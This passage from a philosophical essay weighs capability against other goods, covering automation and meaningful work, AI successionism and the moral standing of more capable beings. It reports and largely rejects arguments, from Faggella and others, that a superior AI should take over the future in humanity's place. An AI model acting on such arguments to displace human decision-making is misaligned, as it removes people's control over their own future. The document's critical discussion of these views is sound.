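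Virtue is harder to explain as a form of capability, since Hurka accepts that a successful conqueror exercises reason to a high degree. A defender of the capability view may say that the conqueror does not use reason well, but if "well" means for good ends, that standard does not come from ability.

Capability does not account for the value of justice either. Suppose a clerical error freed innocent prisoners and locked up the murderers who had framed them. Nobody would have exercised any ability well, but the world would be more just.

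### Choosing without a single scale

Rawls complained that a theory with several principles and no way of weighing them is "but half a conception". A monist who measures everything by capability can at least tell people what to aim for. If goods are incommensurable, pluralists may be unable to say which option is best in the hard cases where people most need advice.

They also face a puzzle about sequences of choices. Suppose a woman chooses music over law. Later she can take a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, but still no worse than her musical one, so she switches. She then switches to a musical career slightly worse than her first, for the same reason. Finally she pays a fee to return to her original musical career, which is plainly better than the one she has. Each step seemed reasonable, but she has paid to end up where she started, like the person who kept paying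 to swap tea, coffee and cocoa.

Pluralists can answer that people do not need a complete ranking to choose sensibly. Sen's rule is to pick an option that is not worse than any other available option. It permits either career and rules out the same legal job at a lower salary. A successful career also takes commitment, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons not to switch. The philosopher John Broome adds that when the woman chose music over law, she also turned down any worse legal career. She may still change her mind, but she has to disown her earlier choice to do so.

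Even uncertain choices between incommensurable prizes are not hopeless. Suppose a coin toss decides what each of two envelopes is worth:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope A | Legal career and £100 | Musical career and £100 |
| Envelope B | Musical career | Legal career |

The philosopher Caspar Hare, whose puzzle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, recommends A. Both envelopes offer an even chance of each career, and A adds £100. Hare's advice is sensible because the woman doesn't know how the coin will land and A improves her prospects. There is still some case against it, since the prize in A is no better than the prize in B however the coin lands.

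People also weigh different goods confidently without a formula. Someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee should stop to treat the victims of a car crash, even though it means breaking a promise. Ross thought it was a mistake to discard such judgements to make ethics simpler, and wrote that loyalty to the facts "is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic".

Some choices remain hard under pluralism. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the Second World War who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who needed him. Pluralism does not settle his choice, but neither would finding out which option would do more to increase somebody's power to bring about outcomes. Monism's advantage is also smaller than it looks, since measuring capability already involves deciding which abilities are worth having.

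### What survives

These objections don't rule out the more modest claim that more capability is good when other things are equal and good aims govern its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "pleasure is good" may mean roughly that, other things being equal, more pleasure is better. A pluralist can say the same about capability without making it the main criterion of the good.

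A gain in capability seldom leaves everything else unchanged. A dam, for example, gives a country electricity but floods a valley where people live. Whether the country should build it depends on what happens to those people as well as on how much power the turbines produce.

At the start of his *Groundwork* (1785), Immanuel Kant explained that qualities such as coolness need good aims, since coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous and more detestable. Philosophers could describe the value of such qualities in two ways, as Hurka shows in discussing sadistic pleasure. Some people think a torturer's pleasure is good as pleasure, though the cruelty makes it bad overall. Others think the cruelty leaves nothing good in it. Similarly, one could regard the efficiency of a dictator's police as a good that his aims outweigh, or as no good at all. Bradford takes the first kind of view of a skilful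 poisoning. On either view, we need to know whom the police arrest before we can judge whether it is good that they have become twice as efficient.

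## The objection that some things lose value when a machine does them

A family might eat the same dinner whether the father or a machine cooked it. If something is missing when the machine cooks, then people doing things has some value apart from the results, and the family could be worse off even if the machine makes a better dinner.

### Mill's automatons

John Stuart Mill gives an early version of this objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try lawsuits and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with these machines, though he calls those people "starved specimens" of what nature can produce.

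Mill is describing the loss of the people here, not objecting to machinery that builds houses. The passage comes from a discussion of someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him. Such a person needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Someone who makes his own plan has to observe, predict, gather information, decide and keep to his decision. Mill thinks these abilities grow stronger only with use, as muscles do.

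He accepts that custom is evidence of what other people have learned, and so has some claim to deference. But he gives three reasons for not simply following it. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be correct but unsuited to a particular person. And even if a custom is good and suits the person, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop that person's abilities. A machine that knew enough about the world and the person could overcome the first two problems but not the third, because following its advice would give the person no practice at judging, even if the advice were always right.

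How much this matters depends on what the person does instead. A farmer who buys a combine harvester stops using her scythe, but she may use her judgment more than before, on prices, soil and repairs. Mill's argument is therefore strongest against handing over the plan of one's life, since he thinks making that plan uses all of a person's faculties.

### The experience machine and the result machine

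In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks whether doing things matters apart from how it feels. He imagines that scientists could float a person in a tank and use electrodes to make her believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences from a large library, and she need not stay out to look after anyone, because other people could plug in too. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

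He then imagines other machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would make the person as brave or as clever as she liked. A result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. If she wanted her village to have a library, it would put up the building she would have built and stock it with the books she would have chosen. Nozick does not discuss this machine in detail, but what disturbs him most about all of them is that they live our lives for us.

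The tank shows at most that people want more than pleasant experiences. The result machine is a better test of whether they want to be the ones who act, because it produces a real library that the neighbours use. Reactions probably depend on what is at stake. Someone who had planned the library for years might feel cheated. But if the machine could produce a vaccine, it would be terribly wrong for a researcher to delay it so that she could develop it herself. Being the one who acts can have value, but far less than other people's lives.

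### Presents, crosswords and conversation

The library is equally useful whoever builds it, but the value of some things depends on who does them. Arthur Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), considers tasks that nobody else, not even a more reliable computer, can properly do for a person. His examples are choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword. Another person who filled in the crossword would spoil it just as much as a computer would.

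Kuflik thinks people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or not, if they keep what he calls background oversight. They must check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw its authority. He also warns that people become more prone to error if they rely on a program so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind its design. Losing touch also makes oversight harder, because a person who can no longer do a task may be unable to tell whether a machine is doing it properly.

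Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, applies a similar idea to art, conversation and work. He argues that the value of many goods depends on how people produce them. It can matter whether a person or a machine contributed to something, he claims, and, separately, people need to contribute something themselves. Lenman thinks that one of our deepest needs is to share in the effort to meet our needs, and that we also have an interest in how far our society includes everyone in that effort.

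People's reactions support the first claim. Suppose a widower gets a condolence letter from one of his wife's colleagues, and later learns that the colleague had a chatbot write it and signed it without reading it. The letter is now worth much less to him, though its words are the same. Even if the colleague's feelings were what had value, and the letter was only evidence of them, a machine's better prose would be no improvement, because it would not be better evidence of those feelings.

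The second claim is harder to defend. The philosopher Jeff Noonan wrote in the New Statesman in 2019 that needing to be needed makes life meaningful, even if machines could replace our hands and minds. But other people need help only when they lack something, and a good doctor does not regret having fewer patients because of a vaccine. People also can't make someone needed by pretending, however kindly they mean it. A grandmother who peels potatoes for her family every Sunday would be hurt to discover that they throw hers away and cook frozen ones. Lenman's argument gives a society a reason to leave people useful things to do, but a much weaker reason to keep anyone waiting for help that a machine could give now.

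### Letting a chatbot decide

In late 2024 a joke on X described "Claude Boys", teenagers who carry Anthropic's chatbot Claude everywhere and constantly ask it what to do. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (2025), hundreds of people online then took up the identity as a performance. The essay opposes living this way, but first it sets out four arguments that a serious defender might give:

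1. People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than a great many statistical ones, and they give too little weight to the future. A system could direct their efforts to where they would do the most good.
2. People are morally confused. Their intuitions evolved for life in small tribes, and a system could draw on more knowledge and reason about it better.
3. People cannot coordinate. Problems such as climate change and pandemics need joint action, which a system could bring about by steering everyone's choices.
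4. People fail to get what they themselves want. They eat and drink too much, for example, and they might be more satisfied with their lives if a system guided them.

Cosmos Institute replies that all four treat a good life as a set of outcomes, whereas choosing, struggling and learning from mistakes are part of a good life. If a system solved every choice in advance, the person would never develop. The essay also argues that loyalties to family and friends lose their character when something else decides how a person acts on them, and that a society stops experimenting when too many people follow one decision rule.

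The reply is strongest against the fourth argument, at least when the person who makes a mistake also bears its consequences. The essay adds that a system might shape people's preferences, so that their later satisfaction shows only that they have learned to like what it gives them. The reply is less convincing against the first argument. If thousands of people die in a famine because donors preferred a charity with a more touching photograph, the donors' growth as decision-makers does not help the people who died.

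Coordination, however, does not require people to let a machine choose for them. Voters can adopt a carbon tax and still decide for themselves how to heat their homes. On moral confusion, the essay points out that people who have almost no idea what the best futures look like cannot be confident they are giving the system the right goal.

### Danaher's case for obsolescence

John Danaher argues in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* that people could welcome being surpassed. He defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, and traces it to a mismatch between people's abilities and the standards around them. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic for scientists and armies became obsolete because electronic computers raised the standard beyond their reach, even though their own skill had not declined.

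Danaher distinguishes actual obsolescence from perceived obsolescence, and narrow obsolescence, which affects particular skills, from general obsolescence:

| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Human computers, once electronic ones were available | An older worker whom employers wrongly think incapable of a job |
| General | Doubtful, except in extreme cases such as a persistent vegetative state | Old people whom a society wrongly thinks have nothing to contribute |

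He doubts that technology could make people obsolete at everything, because people keep finding new purposes and value some activities for their own sake. Machines have long played chess better than people, yet people still enter tournaments and work hard to improve. A company wants its workers mainly for what they produce, but chess players value the skilled play itself. He thinks people value friendship in the same way. He concedes that a society attached to paid work might in practice fail to offer displaced workers anything else.

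Chess is an encouraging example, but not every player reacts this way. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher thinks losing to machines should hurt less than falling behind other people, because it reflects no personal failing and people can face it together. But Lee apparently wanted to be the best, not only to play well, and a machine can make being the best impossible.

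The first of Danaher's two positive arguments is that obsolescence frees people from other people's standards. A fit young man in Nazi Germany would have felt great pressure to serve the regime's aims, while an older or weaker man might have escaped that pressure. Most societies have better aims, but they still push people into careers and qualifications they may not want, and most people must work to survive. Danaher also cites the eighteenth-century writer Madame de Lambert, who thought old age liberated women from the "tyranny of opinion".

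Danaher's second argument is that a culture that welcomed obsolescence could enjoy the benefits of machines without their main drawback. Machines can provide goods more efficiently, but they displace people, which he considers a major problem only where people regard obsolescence as a tragedy. He would therefore give priority to games, relationships and bodily pleasures, and encourage people to value what is rewarding within an activity. He takes the idea that each practice has its own goods and virtues from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. For example, a chess player can be decisive and gracious even if the game serves no further purpose.

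The first argument depends on the society treating its obsolete members humanely, which Danaher himself calls a big "if". Work subjects people to others' demands, but it also gives them wages and the power to strike. People whose labour nobody wants lose both, so they are free to be idle only if someone else pays their living costs.

The second argument assumes that the loss comes mostly from people's attitudes. Danaher gives the example of Albert, who trains for twenty years as a surgeon and finishes just as a robot surpasses him in every relevant way. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but replies that Albert chose surgery from the options his society offered, and probably grew up believing that a career was the main route to happiness. In another culture he might have wanted something else. That may be true, but teaching people not to mind a loss does not show that they have lost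 nothing. Hirji thought Judith's wasted talent would still be tragic if she were pleased with her middling sonnets. The better reason for accepting Albert's misfortune is that patients get better operations from the robot.

### Games when nothing needs doing

Danaher's hope that games could sustain people has a precedent in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid it. A Butterflies and Wheels page, also titled *The Grasshopper*, quotes Suits as saying that people regard adding unnecessary obstacles as irrational in anything except a game. This helps explain the mistake made by the writer who injected herself with chilli extract. She made her essay harder to write, as if it were a game, when she had a reason to get it done.

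Suits imagines a future in which machines grant every wish. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) explains that anyone who needed a house would only have to think of it, and mind-reading machines would build it. Since nobody would have to do one thing to get another, only games would remain, and Suits regards playing them as central to the ideal of human existence. Some of these games would be activities that used to be work. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* describes his example of a carpenter who loves the craft so much that he builds a house by hand, although everybody already has one.

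If Suits is right, machines that do everything better would leave plenty of room for achievement. The carpenter still competently builds a house through his own effort, and the house is real, unlike the novel in Nozick's tank, though no family needs it to live in any more. Games still let people be useful to each other in a small way, since a tennis player needs an opponent and may prefer a human one. But someone who took up carpentry to house people would find this a poor substitute.

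### The achievement gap at work

Machines often take over only part of a job. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that this can open an "achievement gap". The worry, as Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, is that workers no longer play a crucial role in producing valuable results. For example, a radiologist who used to find tumours herself might now mostly confirm what a system has found. She keeps her salary, and her patients may live longer, but fewer of the discoveries are her own achievements. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by software may walk as far as before but make fewer of the decisions.

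Scripter reports that the philosophers Knell and Rüther extend the idea to include "striving gaps", because AI can take away the worthwhile process as well as the credit for the result.

The term "achievement gap" is modelled on "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and nobody seems answerable for it. Tigard's reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that talk of gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. The victim of an accident can demand that somebody answer for it, whereas a correct diagnosis wrongs nobody, even if no human deserves the credit. The radiologist has still lost something that made her work worthwhile. That gives her employer a reason to look for other ways to use her skill, but not to give patients worse diagnoses.

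A common response is that people can find meaning outside work, in sport, family or civic life. Scripter thinks this overlooks how people build their lives around particular activities. Someone who has translated novels for thirty years has friends, habits and a picture of herself that all come from translating, and joining a local choir will not replace them. Scripter is concerned with a period when some people have lost their work while many others still have theirs. His argument is a good reason to worry about the speed of change, but it does not show that people who grow up never expecting to do such work would miss it.

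### Product, activity or somebody's act

Lenman and Danaher are each right about some activities. People may want a product, or they may want to do the activity, or they may want the product as something that a particular person, or at least some person, has done. Two questions help to tell these apart:

1. Would it be just as good if the finished product appeared on the doorstep and nobody had made it specially?
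2. Would the activity still be worth doing if the product vanished as soon as it was finished?

| Activity | On the doorstep | Vanishes afterwards | What people usually want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purifying water, reading a scan | Just as good | Pointless | The product |
| Solving a crossword, playing chess | Pointless | Still worth doing | The activity |
| Choosing a present, writing a condolence letter | Not the same | Pointless | The product as somebody's act |

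If people want only the product, they have a good reason to use a machine that makes it better. If they want to do the activity themselves, the machine's superiority is irrelevant, as a motorbike's speed is to a marathon runner. If they want something because a particular person chose or wrote it, such as a present or a letter, a machine can suggest shops or correct the spelling, but that person still has to choose the present or mean what the letter says.

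The same activity can fall into different rows on different days. On most days the family may want only dinner, but on a birthday they may prefer the father's lopsided cake to a perfect one. Two people can also want different things from the same activity. Albert wants to operate, while his patient wants a working heart. The patient's preference should prevail because it is his heart.

The product of some work is a change in the person who does it. A teacher who assigns an essay wants the pupil to learn to write and has no use for the essay itself. A machine cannot teach him to write by writing the essay for him. The abilities that Mill wanted people to develop are products of this kind.

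The two questions also apply to one task at a time, which can hide the combined effect of many tasks on a person's life. A woman may care only about the product when she asks a system which route to take, what to cook, which flat to rent and which job to apply for. Each answer may be better than the one she would have reached alone. After some years she may find it hard to manage without the system, and she will have let it choose her plan of life without ever deciding to.

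## Whether more capable beings count for more

People can let a machine plan their lives, just as they use satellites to find their way, without owing it anything or believing that it matters more than they do. Some writers nevertheless think that a sufficiently capable machine would have greater moral standing than people, meaning that it would matter more for its own sake. They also think that people should eventually make way for it.

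### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and podcaster, wants people to build what he calls a worthy successor. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of it as a successor that would surpass the whole human species in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". Faggella held a symposium on the idea in 2025. According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place.

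The word "subsequently" in his definition turns a claim about ability into one about value. The argument seems to be:

1. The more capable a being is, the more moral value it has.
2. AI could become more capable than all of humanity.
3. Such an AI would therefore have more moral value than all of humanity.
4. Whatever has the most moral value should determine the future, even if humanity dies out.
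5. People should therefore build such an AI and let it take over.

Faggella calls the relevant kind of capability "potentia", Spinoza's Latin word for power, and means all the abilities that help living things to survive.

The second premise has the most support. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) describes the physicist Max Tegmark's three stages of life, in which trees and insects mostly follow their genes, people can also learn, and a machine could even redesign its own hardware. Shapiro no longer believes in succession, but he still sees no scientific reason why people must always be superior to machines. Far fewer people accept the first premise, though Nick Land and the founders of e/acc come close. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, could accept the fourth premise if "value" meant well-being.

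Faggella also predicts that humanity will probably fade out soon after AI matches human abilities, whatever people want, so they should at least try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". This argument needs only the premise that a good successor is better than a bad one, which many of his opponents accept. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it. But they would consider artificial successors if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity to the brink of extinction. Wanting a good successor if humanity is going to die out anyway doesn't mean that humanity should die out sooner because the successor is more capable.

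### Why ability might affect standing

The first premise needs an explanation of why ability should matter. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers whether a being could have higher moral standing than a human because it feels greater pleasure and pain, is more rational, or is more able to flourish in activities such as friendship.

The capacity to feel, rationality and flourishing all differ from the power to bring about outcomes. A dentist can do far more about toothache than her patients can, but her own toothache hurts no more than theirs. Rationality is closer to capability, and Kant based moral standing on it, but he didn't rank people by how well they reasoned. A judge who thinks brilliantly about duty has no more rights than a dull one. How well a person's life goes is also a separate question from how much that person counts. A man with many close friends may have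 a better life than a lonely man, but a hospital shouldn't give him the lonely man's place in the queue for a kidney.

The strongest case for favoring a machine successor over people is that it might feel more pleasure. If a machine felt as much joy in an hour as a whole village feels in a year, a utilitarian would have a reason to give it the village's electricity. Many people regard this as an objection to utilitarianism, but the reason would at least come from the machine's joy. A machine that was only very good at generating electricity would have no such claim.

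### A successor that feels nothing

The case for succession therefore depends heavily on whether the successor is conscious. Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, states this condition in its title. Faggella himself thinks a worthy successor should be conscious. But then capability isn't enough to give a being moral value, and he needs a different first premise. He could say that value rises with capability among conscious beings, perhaps, but the example of the dentist's toothache counts against that premise too.

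Someone who held that capability alone gives value would have to prefer even the unconscious "zombies" of effective accelerationism (e/acc) to people, provided the zombies could do more. If they replaced people, the zombies might keep perfect records of human music without consciously hearing any of it.

No one has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and mistakes in both directions would be serious. People who wrongly denied that machines were conscious might make them suffer but could later stop, whereas nobody would be left to correct the mistake if humanity died out in favour of machines wrongly thought conscious. A supporter of succession might answer that if the successor would be worth a million times as much as humanity and has a one in ten chance of being conscious, its expected value is 100,000 times humanity's. This makes almost any risk look worthwhile, but only because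 the figure of a million assumes the claim in dispute, that more capable beings count for more.

### The debate over succession

*Alignment and succession*, from the blog No Set Gauge, separates two views that often go together. The first is that AI systems should steer the future, though people might live on. The second is that a universe in which only AI systems had experiences could be better than one with people in it. A person can hold the first view without thinking machines matter more. For example, a Forethought argument for hand-off (transferring most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems) appeals to how well AI systems might reflect on values.

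Some defenders of succession say that AI systems would be our children. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. In the general theory of selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. DNA is one way for this to happen, and culture, which AI systems are inheriting from humans, is another. The post accepts that a novel's imitators, and even pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles, are descendants in this sense. The definition is consistent, but it shows that being a descendant isn't what parents care about. A comment beneath the post says that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity, and rarely to descendants as such.

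No Set Gauge criticizes the search for a single measure of value by which a successor could rank above people. If complexity is what matters, random noise is the most valuable thing by one standard measure. If entropy is what matters, the best universe is a thin cloud of gas. The post accuses Faggella of avoiding such results by inventing a new word, "potentia". A commenter who defends him takes potentia to mean life growing more complex in a way that respects individual people. This ideal is more attractive, but a successor that followed it could not remove people against their will.

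The post also gives the hypothetical example of someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener, livelier and, in his words, "infinitely plantier". Another commenter replies that plastic is an unfair choice. He describes a forest of climbable redwoods that grow peaches and walnuts, with glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes, and asks who would object. He is right that people can improve forests, but the people who walk in the new forest can compare it with the old one and enjoy the difference. Replacing humanity would remove the people whose lives the change was meant to improve.

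Critics disagree about how many people hold such views. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) treats successionists as a distinct group who believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir. Torres thinks the label obscures a more common view, as described in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). On Torres's account, many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but want posthumans to replace our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, and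 the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people are drawn to ideas that make replacement by AI seem heroic, desirable or inevitable. This may explain why successionism spreads, but a successionist could equally say that people reject it because they fear extinction, and neither explanation bears on whether successionism is true.

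The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's podcast, uses "successor" to mean a wiser civilisation that doesn't require anyone to be replaced. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith treats AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly and become better philosophers.

### Nozick's superior beings

A few pages after the experience machine, Nozick asks whether superior beings could sacrifice us for their benefit, as people sacrifice animals for theirs. He describes three kinds of standing that a being might have:

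- Nobody may sacrifice it for the sake of any other being.
- Others may sacrifice it, but only for beings at a higher level.
- Others may sacrifice it for beings at its own level or higher.

Most people put themselves in the first group and animals in the last. Nozick suggests that people may belong in the middle group. Since people have never met a higher being, the rule against sacrificing them would have looked absolute so far either way.

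Nozick then imagines visitors from another planet who pass through all the human stages of moral development in childhood and fourteen more afterward. They can't explain the later stages to us because we are too primitive. They say it is morally permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities, and that they too failed to see this when they were young. Nozick finds the case hard to judge, partly because people know their own moral views may be wrong.

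The visitors' claim is uncomfortable because it resembles what many people believe about animals. Someone who thinks human reason justifies killing pigs for food has to explain why greater reason wouldn't justify killing humans. She could accept that it would, or she could decide that superior ability never justifies sacrificing a creature and stop eating pigs. Otherwise she has to argue that humans have passed a point beyond which further ability makes no difference.

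### Disability and equal worth

Differences in ability among human beings raise the same problem. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that a being's moral standing depends largely on its own psychological capacities. Some people with very severe cognitive disabilities have capacities no greater than those of some animals, so McMahan concludes that the two must be closer in moral standing than most people think. He mainly wants animals to be treated much better, but he also thinks people would have to give up the belief that it is equally wrong to kill any human being.

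Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects this. Sesha cannot speak, but she loves music and is affectionate, and Kittay complains that philosophers who know very little about people like Sesha compare them to animals. She also disputes McMahan's premise, arguing in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that belonging to the human community matters in the way that belonging to a family does, and that a daughter belongs to her family whatever her abilities.

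McMahan accepts that Kittay has special reasons to care for her daughter Sesha, but asks why a stranger should share them. He points out that racists also appeal to group membership. Kittay can answer that parents can't protect a child alone. They need doctors, teachers and neighbours to treat the child as someone who counts, and every human being is somebody's child. This gives strangers a reason to help, though it is less clear that it gives Sesha standing independent of her mother's love.

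Sesha's case is a serious problem for Faggella's first premise, whoever is right about the source of her standing. If moral value rises with capability, Sesha has less than her mother, who has less than a cleverer philosopher. A successionist who applies the principle to machines but not to people needs to give a reason.

### A threshold of ability

Rawls tried to base equality on ability without ranking people. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that people are owed equal justice if they have, to a minimum degree, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. He compares them to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it whether they are near the centre or the edge. On this view, a superintelligent machine with these capacities would be our equal, however far it exceeded the minimum.

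The philosopher Richard Arneson objected in 1999 that any such threshold looks arbitrary. Suppose a test scored these capacities and the minimum were 50. Two people scoring 49 and 51 would have different standing, while two scoring 51 and 99 would have the same standing. If these capacities matter enough to decide who has equal standing, it is strange that differences above the minimum don't matter at all.

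Ian Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) gives the best reply. He thinks that respecting people involves declining to examine and grade their abilities. Similarly, an official at a polling station checks that voters are old enough but doesn't test their knowledge of economics, and most voters would find such a test insulting even if they passed. Carter's view explains why differences above the threshold should not affect how people treat one another. It doesn't show exactly where the threshold should be, or what people owe to those below it. Rawls said only that reaching the minimum is enough to entitle someone to equal justice, so his view leaves room for Kittay's account of why Sesha counts.

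There might also be a second threshold, above the human one. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubted that even greatly enhanced people would have a higher status, because it is hard to say what new capacity would give them one. Nozick's visitors would reply that humans can't understand the capacity. But people have no reason to accept a claim to higher status based on a capacity they can't understand, and anyone who wanted to exploit them could make the same claim.

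### Williams's aliens

People who appeal to thresholds or rankings try to justify human standing by some ability. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, the English philosopher Bernard Williams argues that no such justification is needed. He holds that humans are neither important nor insignificant to the universe, because it has no point of view. In his view, human beings matter to one another, and "it's a human being" is already a reason to rescue a stranger, without any appeal to the stranger's intelligence.

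Williams discusses the charge that caring about someone for being human is "speciesism", a prejudice like racism. Racists seldom think that skin colour is a reason by itself. When challenged, they usually invent false claims about intelligence or character. People who care about someone for being human don't rely on a false claim about her abilities.

Williams also examines the ideal of an impartial observer who feels all the suffering in the world. He thinks that if we really took in that much suffering and let it guide us, we would destroy the planet if we could. He sees this as a reason to doubt that we should model ourselves on such an observer.

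Williams then imagines aliens landing on Earth. They are wise, benevolent and fair-minded, unlike the monsters of science fiction films, whom everyone would expect people to fight. They know a great deal about human history, understand that human prejudices are beyond reform, and conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve until they remove humans. Williams asks what people should do if benevolent aliens reached this conclusion, without claiming that they would. Some people might find the aliens' reasoning sound and want to help them. Williams thinks the only question left to ask those people would be "Which side are you on?"

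Williams uses the story to bring out a loyalty that people already have but rarely notice, because no other species on Earth can argue for its own side. He doesn't think this loyalty permits cruelty to animals, and he admits that there is much to loathe about human beings. But he warns against trying to justify humanity to some higher authority. He thinks people who try will either deceive themselves that they have succeeded or see that they have failed and come to hate humanity.

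### Whether this is only partiality

An obvious objection is that a white supremacist can also ask which side someone is on. Group loyalty also has limits. A German who helped the Allies against the Nazis was right to do so, and "they are your own people" would have been a poor argument against it.

Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, bases her opposition to successionism on "a preference toward my own kind". She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She adds that biology has hardwired this preference into her. One commenter replies that he has a hardwired urge to hurt his opponents and works hard to suppress it. He is right that an instinct's biological origin does not justify it.

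A better answer is that even a stranger with no attachment to Panickssery's family should agree that nobody may kill or sterilise them to make room for better people, so refusing to be replaced doesn't require bias. People who refuse to step aside take nothing from a successor that doesn't exist yet, unlike the white supremacist, who wants to deny outsiders what he owes them. The German who helped the Allies wanted to stop his country's crimes, which didn't require Germans to die out. If Williams's aliens want to stop people doing harm, they could likewise restrain people without wiping them out.

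This answer covers only forced replacement. Suppose instead that people gradually come to prefer AI companions to children, and the last human dies peacefully in old age. Nobody has violated anyone's rights, so any objection rests on a preference about who comes next. Panickssery would accept slow change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She compares the kind of future she objects to with one in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. But one critic of *Alignment and succession* feels no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to the AI systems that might exist instead. If he isn't wronging anybody, Panickssery can't show that he is mistaken just by describing what she prefers. She can still point out that most people share her preference, and that a few companies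 have no right to decide for everyone.

### What each side has to give up

None of these positions lets its supporters keep everything they might want:

| Position | What its supporters have to give up |
|---|---|
| Standing rises with capability | The equal standing of human beings, including those with severe disabilities |
| Everyone above a threshold of ability has equal standing | Any higher standing for a successor, and any superiority over AI systems that pass the threshold |
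| Being human is enough for standing | The claim that human abilities are what make humans special |
| The future should contain as much value as possible, whoever has it | The right of existing people not to be replaced |

The threshold view and the view that being human is enough are compatible, because there may be more than one way to qualify. Together they protect both Sesha and a conscious machine that can reason about right and wrong, and they lead to fewer implausible conclusions than the other two views. Such a machine would have a claim to fair treatment, and perhaps to a share in decisions that affect it. But it would have no claim to humanity's place, just as a talented family new to a town has no claim to its neighbours' houses.

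## The argument from accuracy: when a better performer's verdict should replace one's own

A machine that is right more often than a person does not necessarily matter more, but its record may give that person a reason to accept its answers. The main argument for accepting them began as a theory of political authority. Raz addressed the problem of submitting to another person's will by arguing that a legitimate authority serves people by helping them do what they already had reason to do.

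### Raz's conditions for authority

On Raz's account, a legitimate command gives a person a reason to do as it directs, and a second reason not to act on certain considerations against it. He calls the second one an exclusionary reason. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions for authority in Raz's work and a fourth that Raz may or may not require:

1. **Normal justification.** The person would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority guide her than if she did not.
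2. **Independence.** On the matter in question, acting on those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.
3. **Dependence.** The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.
4. **Knowability.** She can form a reliable belief that the authority meets the other three conditions.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, applies the theory to a yacht club whose directors ban inflatable slides from the marina. The directors are better placed than the members to judge how to run the marina, they have already considered the reasons for and against slides, and few members mind whether they settle the question themselves. A member should therefore obey the ban without reopening the argument. The directors' verdict pre-empts her own reasons, meaning that it replaces them. Such an exclusionary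 reason defeats even weighty considerations within its scope but has no effect on those outside it, so the ban presumably doesn't apply to a member who throws a slide to someone who is drowning.

The independence condition limits what accuracy can justify. A system might be better than a woman at predicting which of two suitors would make her happy and still have no authority over whom she marries.

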